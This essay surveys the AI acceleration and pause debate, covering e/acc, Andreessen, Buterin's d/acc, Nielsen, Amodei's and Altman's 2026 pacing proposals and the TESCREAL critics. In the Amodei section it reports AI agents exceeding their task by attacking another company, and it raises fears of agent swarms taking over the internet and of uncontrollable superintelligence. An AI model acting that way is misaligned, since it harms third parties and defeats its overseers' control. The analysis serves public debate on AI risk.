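Some opponents of a pause had organised before anyone proposed one. In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement for the fastest possible technological growth. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several people replied by asking what e/acc was. Over the next few years other techno-optimists moved closer to AI safety advocates. By the end of 2026 these techno-optimists included the heads of two companies building the most powerful AI systems.

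### From thermodynamics to a duty to accelerate

Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a computing company called Extropic. Two months after his announcement, he and another pseudonymous writer explained the movement's ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). The notes begin with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's theory of what happens to matter when energy keeps flowing through it. Some arrangements of particles absorb energy and release it as heat more readily than others, and a change that releases a lot of heat is hard to reverse. Under the right conditions, matter therefore tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and releasing energy.

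The founders extend this theory from particles to economies. They hold that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into more entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. In their account, living things copy themselves because more copies use more energy, and intelligence helps them find that energy. They also describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to where they help civilisation grow. Each step is more speculative than the one before. Even a sympathetic blog post, Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, includes the view that explaining life and consciousness will require new physics.

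The founders have so far described what tends to happen. They then write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by helping the process along. But if physics favours civilisations that use more energy, that shows only that such civilisations are likely. The founders need a further premise about what is good to conclude that people ought to create them.

One candidate principle is that people should promote whatever nature tends towards. Hardly anyone believes this in general. A reader's comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because it is the will of the universe that her body should decay and feed younger organisms. The principle could also favour the tumour, which is very good at capturing energy and copying itself.

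A better premise is that intelligence and consciousness are valuable, so the universe should contain more of them. The founders seem to believe this, since they want the "light of consciousness" to reach the stars. But the moral argument then rests entirely on this premise, and thermodynamics shows at most that the goal is achievable. The premise also doesn't favour speed. Bostrom started from a similar one in 2003 and concluded that people should accept very long delays to make survival more likely. An accelerationist who accepts the premise must still show that going faster is safe, or at least safer than waiting.

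An accelerationist could instead argue that resistance is futile, because societies that grow quickly will outcompete the rest. This gives one country a reason to keep up with its rivals, but it doesn't give all of them a reason to speed up together. And if the outcome were inevitable, nobody would need a movement to bring it about. Physics doesn't determine how fast we should go either, since even a change that physics favors can be very slow. At ordinary pressure, for example, diamond is less stable than graphite and tends to turn into it, but too slowly for anyone to notice.

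e/acc's founders also distance themselves from transhumanism. They write that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, does not favor biological minds and life over other kinds, and they compare a strictly transhumanist outlook to the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Some accelerationists would accept AI as humanity's replacement. Others simply want faster growth and care more about the movement's economic argument than its physics.

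### Competition when one failure can be fatal

The economic argument resembles Max More's. Verdon and his co-author say that regulators work from simple models of a complicated society, receive incomplete information and may be corrupt. They argue that markets adapt better because many people try different things at once. They support this with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their summary, a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness.

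Selection works faster when a population varies more. Suppose half of a population leaves 1.1 offspring each and the other half leaves 0.9, for an average of 1.0. If offspring resemble their parents, the average will rise to 1.01 in the next generation, because the more fertile group has become slightly more common. If the two halves leave 1.5 and 0.5 instead, the average will rise to 1.25. By analogy, a regulator who makes every company build AI in the same way may prevent the discovery of a much better way.

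Selection improves a population only if the failures die out and the successes survive them. If one failure can destroy everyone, variety becomes dangerous. Suppose a hundred companies each try a different design, and each design independently has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. The chance that at least one does is about 10%. More variety would improve the best design, but it would also increase the chance that somebody builds one that kills everyone. The founders' argument is therefore a good reason to leave restaurants or battery makers alone, but it doesn't extend to superintelligence unless the failures would stay local.

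### Andreessen's charge of murder

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought similar ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Fortune (2023) reported that he described markets and innovation as a "techno-capital machine" that will spiral upward for ever. He argued that AI could prevent many common causes of death, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He then called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder", a claim 404 Media highlighted.

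Andreessen's claim that AI would save lives is plausible for many kinds of AI. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his examples, which include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Road crashes alone kill more than a million people a year. But better driving software doesn't require superintelligence, and the pause that campaigners had proposed that spring would not have affected most of it. His examples are a strong objection to slowing every kind of AI, but a weaker one to slowing only the most powerful systems, unless those systems would save lives that narrower ones could not.

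Even if delaying AI would lead to deaths, they have to be weighed against the risk that AI kills everyone. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then mean 6 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 0.075% chance of killing everyone has the same expected death toll. Someone who thinks a year of safety work would reduce the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points should therefore prefer to wait, even without counting future generations, while someone who thinks the work would achieve nothing should agree with Andreessen that AI shouldn't be delayed.

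The word "murder" does not help with this comparison. A regulator who holds back a drug for testing may cause deaths, perhaps too many, but does not intend them. If Andreessen counts unintended deaths as murder anyway, he must also count deaths caused by a hastily released AI. The charge would then apply to both sides, and the only way to choose between them would be to estimate how many deaths each policy would cause.

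Making such estimates is part of risk management, which Andreessen included in his list of enemies, along with sustainability, the precautionary principle, tech ethics and existential risk. He said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, and described these ideas as part of a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. A commentary in Fortune (2023) called the manifesto a tirade against "collectivism, institutions, and risk management". Axios thought Andreessen would have made a powerful case about the dangers of slowing innovation if he had stopped before the list.

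Existential risk is an odd item for Andreessen to include in his list. It is a category of possible events, and even someone who thinks AI poses no such risk needs the category to say so. Bostrom's definition also includes permanent stagnation, so Andreessen could have used the term for his own worst fear. A transhumanist can accept nearly everything Andreessen wrote about medicine and growth, but accepting this item would mean giving up part of the Transhumanist Declaration.

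His firm has since described the manifesto more mildly. In January 2026 it reissued a podcast episode by Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) with a summary that presents the manifesto as an argument that technology "can be a force for growth, progress, and abundance", which Yudkowsky would agree with.

Peter Thiel, an investor who had once helped fund Yudkowsky's institute, went further than Andreessen in 2025 by criticising people as well as ideas. He gave a series of private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition takes power before the end of the world. That October, The Washington Post reported from recordings that Thiel had described a modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop science, and had named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. He feared that people frightened of catastrophe would accept a world government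 in exchange for safety.

The political worry deserves an answer, because any institution with the power to close every AI laboratory in the world might abuse that power. But this is an objection to particular ways of enforcing a ban, and it doesn't affect whether superintelligence is dangerous. It also applies poorly to Yudkowsky, who wants to stop one technology and would like others, such as gene therapy for intelligence, to go faster.

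### Ngo's techno-humanism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, replied to Andreessen's manifesto in autumn 2023. He thought Andreessen was right about almost all of history. One of his examples was a malaria vaccine that spent 23 years in clinical trials, six of them because of precautions the World Health Organization required after other regulators had approved it. Ngo accepted that technology had also made wars larger, allowed factory farming and brought engineered pandemics within reach, but he wrote that he would still be a techno-optimist if these were the main problems.

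Ngo was not a techno-optimist, because he expected AI systems to become agents with values of their own. Techno-optimists trust free people to improve the world because people mostly push it towards what people value. AI agents that make many of the world's decisions will push it towards whatever they value. They might turn out wiser and kinder than we are, and Ngo considered a good outcome the most likely. But we can't infer this from the historical record, because humans made all the decisions in the past.

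He called his alternative "techno-humanism", borrowing the term from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Its supporters would pursue a scientific understanding of human values and artificial minds as well as more powerful machines. They might study what motivates AI systems or test new methods of voting online. Ngo did not say how much understanding people need before they build the next system, though he thought haste gains little on a cosmic scale. That point, like Bostrom's 2003 argument, offers little to people who will die of old age during a delay.

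### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, gave a more practical answer to the question of which technologies to accelerate. In his essay "My techno-optimism" (November 2023), he agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it usually does great harm. He made an exception for AI because he saw it as a new kind of mind that might surpass human minds and become the most powerful species. He expected some people to survive even a terrible war or severe climate change, but thought a hostile superintelligence might kill everyone, even people who had moved to Mars.

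Buterin was nearly as worried about AI that obeys its operators as about AI that does not. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and automated surveillance and armies could free them from that dependence. He therefore wanted to reduce the danger of superintelligence without concentrating power, and distrusted plans to make it safe by entrusting it to one company or government.

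His proposal, d/acc, was to accelerate technologies that favour defence. The "d" can also stand for decentralisation or democracy. To sort a technology, one asks whether it makes it easier to protect people or to attack and control them. Buterin's reason for caring about this was partly political. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to conquer, which helped small communities there to govern themselves, and he hoped that technology could give everybody a similar advantage. He looked for it in several areas:

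- Against physical attack and disruption, he favoured sturdier infrastructure and ways for communities to produce their own essentials.
- Against disease, he favoured cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines.
- Against hackers, he favoured cryptography and software whose correctness programmers can prove mathematically.
- Against deception, he favoured tools that help people judge claims without a central censor, such as the notes that users of X add to misleading posts.

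This is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but adds a preference for decentralised defences. It works best for technologies that are hard to use for attack, such as air filters, which protect people from a virus but are of little use to someone who wants to spread one. AI is much harder to classify as defensive or offensive. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first, so it favours defence only if the software's owners can find and repair the flaws before an attacker uses them.

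In January 2025 Buterin said what he would accept if superintelligence might arrive before the defences did. His first choice was legal liability. He preferred to place it mainly on the users of AI, because they decide what a system does, and because liability would give them a reason to prefer tools that extend their abilities over machines that act independently. This would burden small developers less than most liability proposals, but it has the familiar weakness that no user could pay for a global catastrophe.

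If liability was not enough, Buterin was prepared to consider a "soft pause" on large-scale computing hardware. The pause would cut the computing power available worldwide by perhaps 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received new digital signatures every week from several international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could quietly exempt a favoured company or army.

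If the world's computing power for AI doubled every year, losing 90% of it would return it to its level of about three years earlier, and losing 99% to its level of nearly seven years earlier. But governments would have to require the mechanism long before an emergency, because chips without it would keep working. Researchers could also use the pause to find methods that need less computing power. Buterin, a self-described techno-optimist, was willing to consider switching off most of the world's AI hardware, but only as a last resort.

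### Whether defence can keep up with superintelligence

Buterin's plan depends on there being a defence to accelerate. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) questions this in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, which he wrote after a personal crisis over whether to work on technology at all. He asks whether people will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple and inexpensive procedure by which an ordinary person or a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. No such recipe is known today, but Nielsen thinks that under present institutions people will probably find one eventually, and that superintelligence would bring the discovery much closer.

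Whether a discovery is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what people have already built. A deadly germ does little harm to a population that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous to a country that already has an effective shield. These examples support Buterin because they show how much the order of inventions can matter. But Nielsen also considers "dominant" recipes, which are extremely difficult to defend against no matter what else people have invented. His clearest example is a cheap method of making a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He doesn't expect anyone to find such a method, but he thinks an easily made, self-replicating machine is plausible. The only protection might then be to suppress the lines of research that lead to it.

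Defences can also fail because they take longer to deploy than an attack. Suppose a superintelligence could design a virus and its vaccine in the same afternoon. The virus would spread by itself, while the vaccine would still need factories, refrigerators and people willing to take it. Faster thinking shortens the design stage for both sides, so manufacturing and delivery account for more of the defender's delay. Clean-air systems would help against many viruses, which is a good reason to build them in advance.

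Buterin hoped that people would eventually keep up with AI by merging with it, for example through brain-computer interfaces. Nielsen warns that such devices might create new opportunities for misuse even if they help against a rogue machine. He thinks the amount of power a superintelligence confers matters more than whether it obeys somebody, since a perfectly obedient one could be disastrous in the hands of a doomsday cult.

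Nielsen amends techno-optimism by adding that a civilisation has to supply enough safety to match its growing power. Markets readily supply the power because people pay for it. People have dealt with past dangers surprisingly well, so he would leave the problem to later generations if he didn't expect superintelligence to produce new dangers faster than people are used to handling them. On his argument, d/acc is still worth doing because most dangers are probably not dominant recipes, but an optimist who relies on defence alone is betting that none of them are.

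### How Amodei came to favour a slower pace

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts the strongest part of Andreessen's case. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, and might double the human lifespan. A transhumanist of the 1990s could have written much of the essay. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), Amodei explained that he had wanted the earlier essay to give people something inspiring to fight for, and that accelerationists and safety advocates had both failed to do so.

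*The Adolescence of Technology* was about the dangers humanity would have to survive first. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings. By June, Amodei was complaining that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology, and he was still asking mainly for better rules.

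In September, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their assigned task. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

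His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he favoured checkpoints where a model that reached a certain level of ability could go no further until its developer had shown it was safe.

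Amodei still thought the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Today's models show real misbehaviour that researchers can examine, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

He is probably right that alignment researchers can learn more from stronger models. But the signatories of 2023 also wanted outside auditors, regulators and shared safety rules, and people could have started on those without a dangerous model to study. Three years later Amodei was proposing some of the same institutions, when he believed there might be only months to spare. The next generation of models will also always be more informative than the present one, so a developer could use his argument to keep postponing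 a slowdown until the models were too dangerous to study.

Amodei feels the harm of delay personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He and Andreessen agree that slower progress means some people will die who might have lived, but they disagree about how large the danger is and whether developers would use the extra time well.

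### The developers' dispute over pace

Some people in the industry already had similar ideas. Four days before Amodei's essay, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped for a slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted to prepare the option of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

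OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Amodei on the day the essay appeared. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. He saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the evaluators but wanted AI's benefits to spread faster and warned against leaving control to a few companies.

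Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the most prominent dissenter among the developers. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. He was defending each company's right to decide when to wait. Separate decisions work if each company bears most of the harm from its own mistakes, or if its rivals are equally careful. But a company that waits alone loses customers to its rivals, which is why Amodei wanted companies to coordinate.

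The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives, as did critics with very different politics. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was likely to produce the worst outcomes, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead gains if everyone else slows down too. This is a good reason to have somebody other than Amodei set the pace, though he could be self-interested and still be right about the danger.

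Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Each response makes the other side's fear more reasonable. But the White House later agreed to a voluntary accord with leading companies that, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

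### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in November

On 30 November 2026 both companies went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. But he now wanted laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly AI could improve itself. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a model could start building its own successor without human involvement. Regulators could also block models that passed certain levels of ability without matching safeguards.

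Anthropic took some steps without waiting for the law. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from work on its models' abilities to work on safety. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

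These delays are short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei had said in September would make a large difference. The proposed legal wait could add up to more, because it would apply each time AI systems produced a successor. If they were ready to produce four, one soon after another, four waits of 60 to 90 days would total eight months to a year. The rule would therefore delay an unusually fast chain of improvements the most, which is sensible.

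Amodei also disagreed with people who, like Max More, want to rely mainly on liability. He argued that developers should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause but also be regulated. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with him about this but not about Anthropic's wider strategy. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a successful company's good practices spread to its rivals as they compete for staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to do the same. He considers Anthropic's idea of the "top" woefully inadequate. If he is right, the whole industry could adopt better practices and still be unsafe.

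A few hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, because even a system that shared our values might be so far beyond our understanding that we could no longer control it. Altman admitted that this position did not come naturally to him. As NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports, he wrote, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

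Such a limit needs a measure of intelligence, and OpenAI suggested starting with perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower score. The measure is precise and hard to dispute, but further training and better tools can make a model much more capable of planning or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI therefore wants to use perplexity alongside other tests. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that getting all the leading developers to agree on any method will be difficult.

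Altman would let the limits rise as confidence in safety grows and "as human capabilities grow". The second condition gives transhumanists a reason to support him. If the permitted gap between people and machines stayed fixed, every advance in human intelligence would allow a more intelligent machine, and research on enhancing people would make superintelligence safer to build. More's reply to Joy rested on a similar hope. But machines improve within months, and nobody has yet found a way to raise adult intelligence by much, so for now the condition would mainly slow AI development.

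OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Under Bostrom's original definition, never building it could itself be an existential disaster if people had no other way to become posthuman. A transhumanist might accept the commitment anyway, because people who keep control can change their minds later.

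## Critics who treat transhumanism and AI safety as one ideology, 2021 to 2026

Several critics place Yudkowsky and Andreessen in the same movement, although Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence and Andreessen thinks that slowing AI down at all will cause deaths. The critics say that both men want a posthuman future and disagree only about how to reach it, and that anyone who dislikes that future should therefore distrust AI safety advocates as well as accelerationists.

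### The techno-utopian approach to existential risk

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both study existential risk, made a more limited criticism in 2021. In a later version, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated their field since Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s. It has three elements:

- Transhumanism, which they define as the view that there is value in exploring posthuman ways of living.
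- Total utilitarianism, the view that people should make the total amount of well-being as large as possible, no matter who enjoys it or when.
- Strong longtermism, the view that in at least some situations people ought to choose whatever they expect to have the best effects on the very long-term future.

Transhumanists hope that future lives will be far better than ours. Total utilitarians add up the value of all those lives, and strong longtermists let the total outweigh the needs of people alive today. Someone who accepts all three views will consider it a catastrophe if humanity never becomes posthuman, even if no one is killed.

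Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree with this, and they object that it makes the two outcomes morally equivalent. It doesn't quite do that, since burglary and murder are both crimes but differ in seriousness. But researchers who use the definition will try to prevent a future that many people might be happy to live in.

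The approach is unusual. Cremer and Kemp cite one survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. They admit that an unpopular view can be true, but they worry more about power, because a small group with rich donors and access to governments might recommend measures that do more harm than good. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that countries might have to attack a country that refused to restrict nanotechnology, and the public would surely want a say on a recommendation like that.

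Cremer and Kemp propose studying how catastrophes happen separately from what would make the future good, and giving the public more influence over which risks to take. This separation is largely possible. An engineer can estimate the chance that a dam will burst without deciding how many people should live in the valley a thousand years from now. So although Cremer and Kemp object to transhumanism's influence on extinction research, they don't think only transhumanists have a reason to do it. They also call the techno-utopian approach an "ideal type", meaning that individual thinkers may accept some parts of it and reject others.

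### The steps of the TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, linked the ideas more closely in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They grouped seven outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and cosmists hold views close to those of the extropians. Rationalists belong to a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve reasoning, and effective altruists use evidence to try to do as much good as possible. Gebru and Torres argue that this "bundle" is driving companies to build artificial general intelligence.

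The critics first point out that many people belong to several of the groups, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky did, and that the groups share wealthy supporters. These include Musk, Altman, Thiel, Buterin and Andreessen, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper. Shared money helps explain why these ideas get so much attention, but it hasn't made the funders and recipients agree. Thiel helped fund Yudkowsky's institute and later cited him as an example of a modern Antichrist. Buterin would consider switching off most of the world's AI hardware, which Andreessen would presumably regard as mass murder.

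Gebru and Torres argue that all seven outlooks descend from eugenics. Early eugenicists, following the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the possibility of improving people within one generation. Transhumanism links the two waves, because eugenicists such as the biologist Julian Huxley first developed it. In the Tribune interview *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres called transhumanism "basically eugenics on steroids". Torres's encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL* adds nineteenth-century Russian cosmism as another root.

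Several governments sterilised people by force in the name of eugenics, and Nazi Germany also murdered well over 100,000 disabled people. Most transhumanists reject coercion, and Sandberg's right of morphological freedom forbids anyone to impose a change on another person's body. This is an important difference, but children cannot consent to the genes their parents choose, and parents may feel pressure to choose what everyone else chooses. Gebru and Torres also say that contempt for supposedly inferior people persists in these communities, citing the preoccupation with IQ and support for the work of Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. Such attitudes would be a good reason not to let the people who hold them decide who benefits from AI, but they would not make superintelligence any less dangerous.

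In the third step, Gebru and Torres describe hopes of utopia and fears of apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres's conclusion that effective altruists' and effective accelerationists' visions of the future are "more or less identical". The visions do overlap, in that Yudkowsky and the founders of e/acc both want conscious minds to spread among the stars. But Yudkowsky insists that those minds must inherit human values in detail, so he would be horrified by many futures that some accelerationists would accept.

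Even if everyone hoped for the same future, the disagreement about risk would still matter. Two parents who both want their daughter to recover from an illness can still have a serious disagreement about an operation that might kill her.

Finally, Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of this future is already harming people. They say nobody can design adequate tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and should not be used for. Training one takes enormous amounts of energy and data, and much of the damage falls on people who are already badly off. They also say that warnings about extinction let companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they release unsafe products.

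The point about testing is good, and many AI safety researchers would accept it. The complaint about companies is also fair to some of these researchers, since people founded OpenAI and Anthropic partly out of fear of superintelligence. It is much less fair to Yudkowsky, who wants both companies to stop.

### Replies from people inside and outside the movement

In the *Asterisk* essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan grants that the acronym has a use. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares using the acronym to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. The phrase "liberal democracy" would teach the peasant something important, because Republicans and Democrats agree about voting,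 free speech and equality before the law, but he could not use it to predict how either party would vote on a tax bill. Similarly, "TESCREAL" gives little help in predicting what somebody thinks about pausing AI.

In Brennan's view, Torres disagrees with longtermists mainly about facts. People who think AI might cause extinction within thirty years worry about AI, while people who don't think so worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That last claim is too strong, because counting future people raised the acceptable delay in Bostrom's comparison of safety with speed from about 13 months to 10 million years. But the philosophy makes no difference to someone who thinks the risk is zero, and little to someone who thinks it is 90% and that a few years of work would remove most of it.

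Torres (2023) observed in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while described him as a "TESCREAList". He may have been joking, and four months after Torres wrote this, he published a manifesto that listed existential risk, an idea most longtermists consider central, among his enemies.

TESCREAL also has critics on the left. Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025) is a podcast episode with James Hughes, an advocate of democratic transhumanism, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University. Their earlier essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", called the concept a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible beliefs. They want the left to develop its own ideas about future technology and not leave the subject to billionaires. Hughes shows that transhumanists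 need not share the politics of Silicon Valley. But Gebru and Torres write mostly about people with money and power, few of whom are socialists.

In *Against Contractionism*, published in Mindplex Magazine, David Wood objects to an interview with Torres by R.U. Sirius, a long-time associate of transhumanism. Wood compares using the acronym TESCREAL to blaming every atheist for Stalin's crimes. He calls himself a transhumanist but not a longtermist. He wants technology to improve the lives of people living today, and the catastrophes he fears are those that would kill large numbers of them. He admits that transhumanism has attracted people with unpleasant attitudes, but regards those attitudes as departures from its values.

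Wood's example shows that a transhumanist can take the danger of AI seriously without giving special weight to people who do not yet exist. It refutes Torres's more sweeping remarks about what TESCREALists as a group want. It is less damaging to the paper, because Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone working towards artificial general intelligence shares these ideologies, and a claim about which ideas have influenced an industry can be true despite many individual exceptions.

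### Whether Yudkowsky and Soares hid their transhumanism

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Torres responded in the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, accusing them of concealing a "radical transhumanist agenda".

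The first of Torres's two main accusations is that readers will take the book's title to mean nobody should ever build superintelligence, though Yudkowsky and Soares only think nobody should build it yet. In a 2024 report, MIRI wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic", and that humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely".

The second accusation concerns the word "extinction". Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it does so without leaving posthuman descendants. Torres says that Yudkowsky and Soares object only to final extinction, and quotes Yudkowsky's remarks as evidence. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he did not mind being replaced by a better organism, but "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better". Asked about sacrificing humanity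 to create superintelligences that enjoyed life and cared about one another, he said that if this were the only reliable way to get them, "I would ultimately make that trade-off". In another conversation he imagined clearing all the humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park.

Torres drew all this from public sources. MIRI published the report, Yudkowsky made the remarks in publicly available conversations, and he has defended transhumanism in essays since at least 2007. Torres thinks the book's title leaves out a condition, but Yudkowsky and Soares state it in the introduction, where they limit their prediction to a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. Torres also quotes them as writing that alignment is "possible to solve in principle", which they would be unlikely to write if they wanted readers to think the danger was permanent.

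The remaining charge is that the book says too little about the future its authors hope for. This hardly matters to most readers, just as an engineer who warns that a bridge will collapse need not mention that he would like to build a bigger one later. But it could matter to a reader who thinks superintelligence should never exist. She might campaign for a treaty, then discover that her allies intend to repeal it as soon as scientists have solved alignment, and she would have reason to wish she had known that earlier.

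Torres also reads some of the remarks less charitably than they deserve. Yudkowsky said that sacrificing humanity was not the choice people actually face. Torres reports this but adds that Yudkowsky would "happily" make the trade, which Yudkowsky did not say. In the conversation about the park, Yudkowsky saw a case for letting living people choose eternal youth without enhancing their brains. But he questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once better ones were possible, and he compared an ordinary child to a "crippled" one. That comparison is offensive and supports the accusation of eugenics better than anything in the movement's history, but it does not amount to a plan to kill anyone.

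Torres argues that our species disappears whether or not people can control superintelligence, so "the outcome is the same either way". That may be true for the species, but for a forty-year-old woman, dying next year is very different from living for centuries while gradually changing into something else, particularly if she can refuse the change. People who value the human species for its own sake may still mourn its disappearance, but most people who fear extinction also fear being killed.

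Torres favors a stricter policy than Yudkowsky does. Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone, thinks control is impossible, and wants a permanent ban. The argument that control is impossible comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares safe self-improving AI to a perpetual motion machine because every new version would have to be as safe as the last. If each of 1,000 revisions had a 0.1% chance of going fatally wrong, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. But if the risk started at 0.1% and halved with each revision, because each version was better at checking its successor, the total risk would never exceed 0.2%. No known law rules this out in the way that physics rules out perpetual motion.

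### Becker's book and Ćirković's review

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, criticised a wider range of targets in *More Everything Forever* (2025), including transhumanism, research on existential risk, effective altruism and plans to settle other planets. He argues that most of humanity's greatest problems are social and require social solutions, so neither more energy nor more intelligence is likely to solve them. He thinks Silicon Valley's leaders and "their kept futurists" have distracted people from this. Unlike Torres, he does not believe superintelligence is a real danger.

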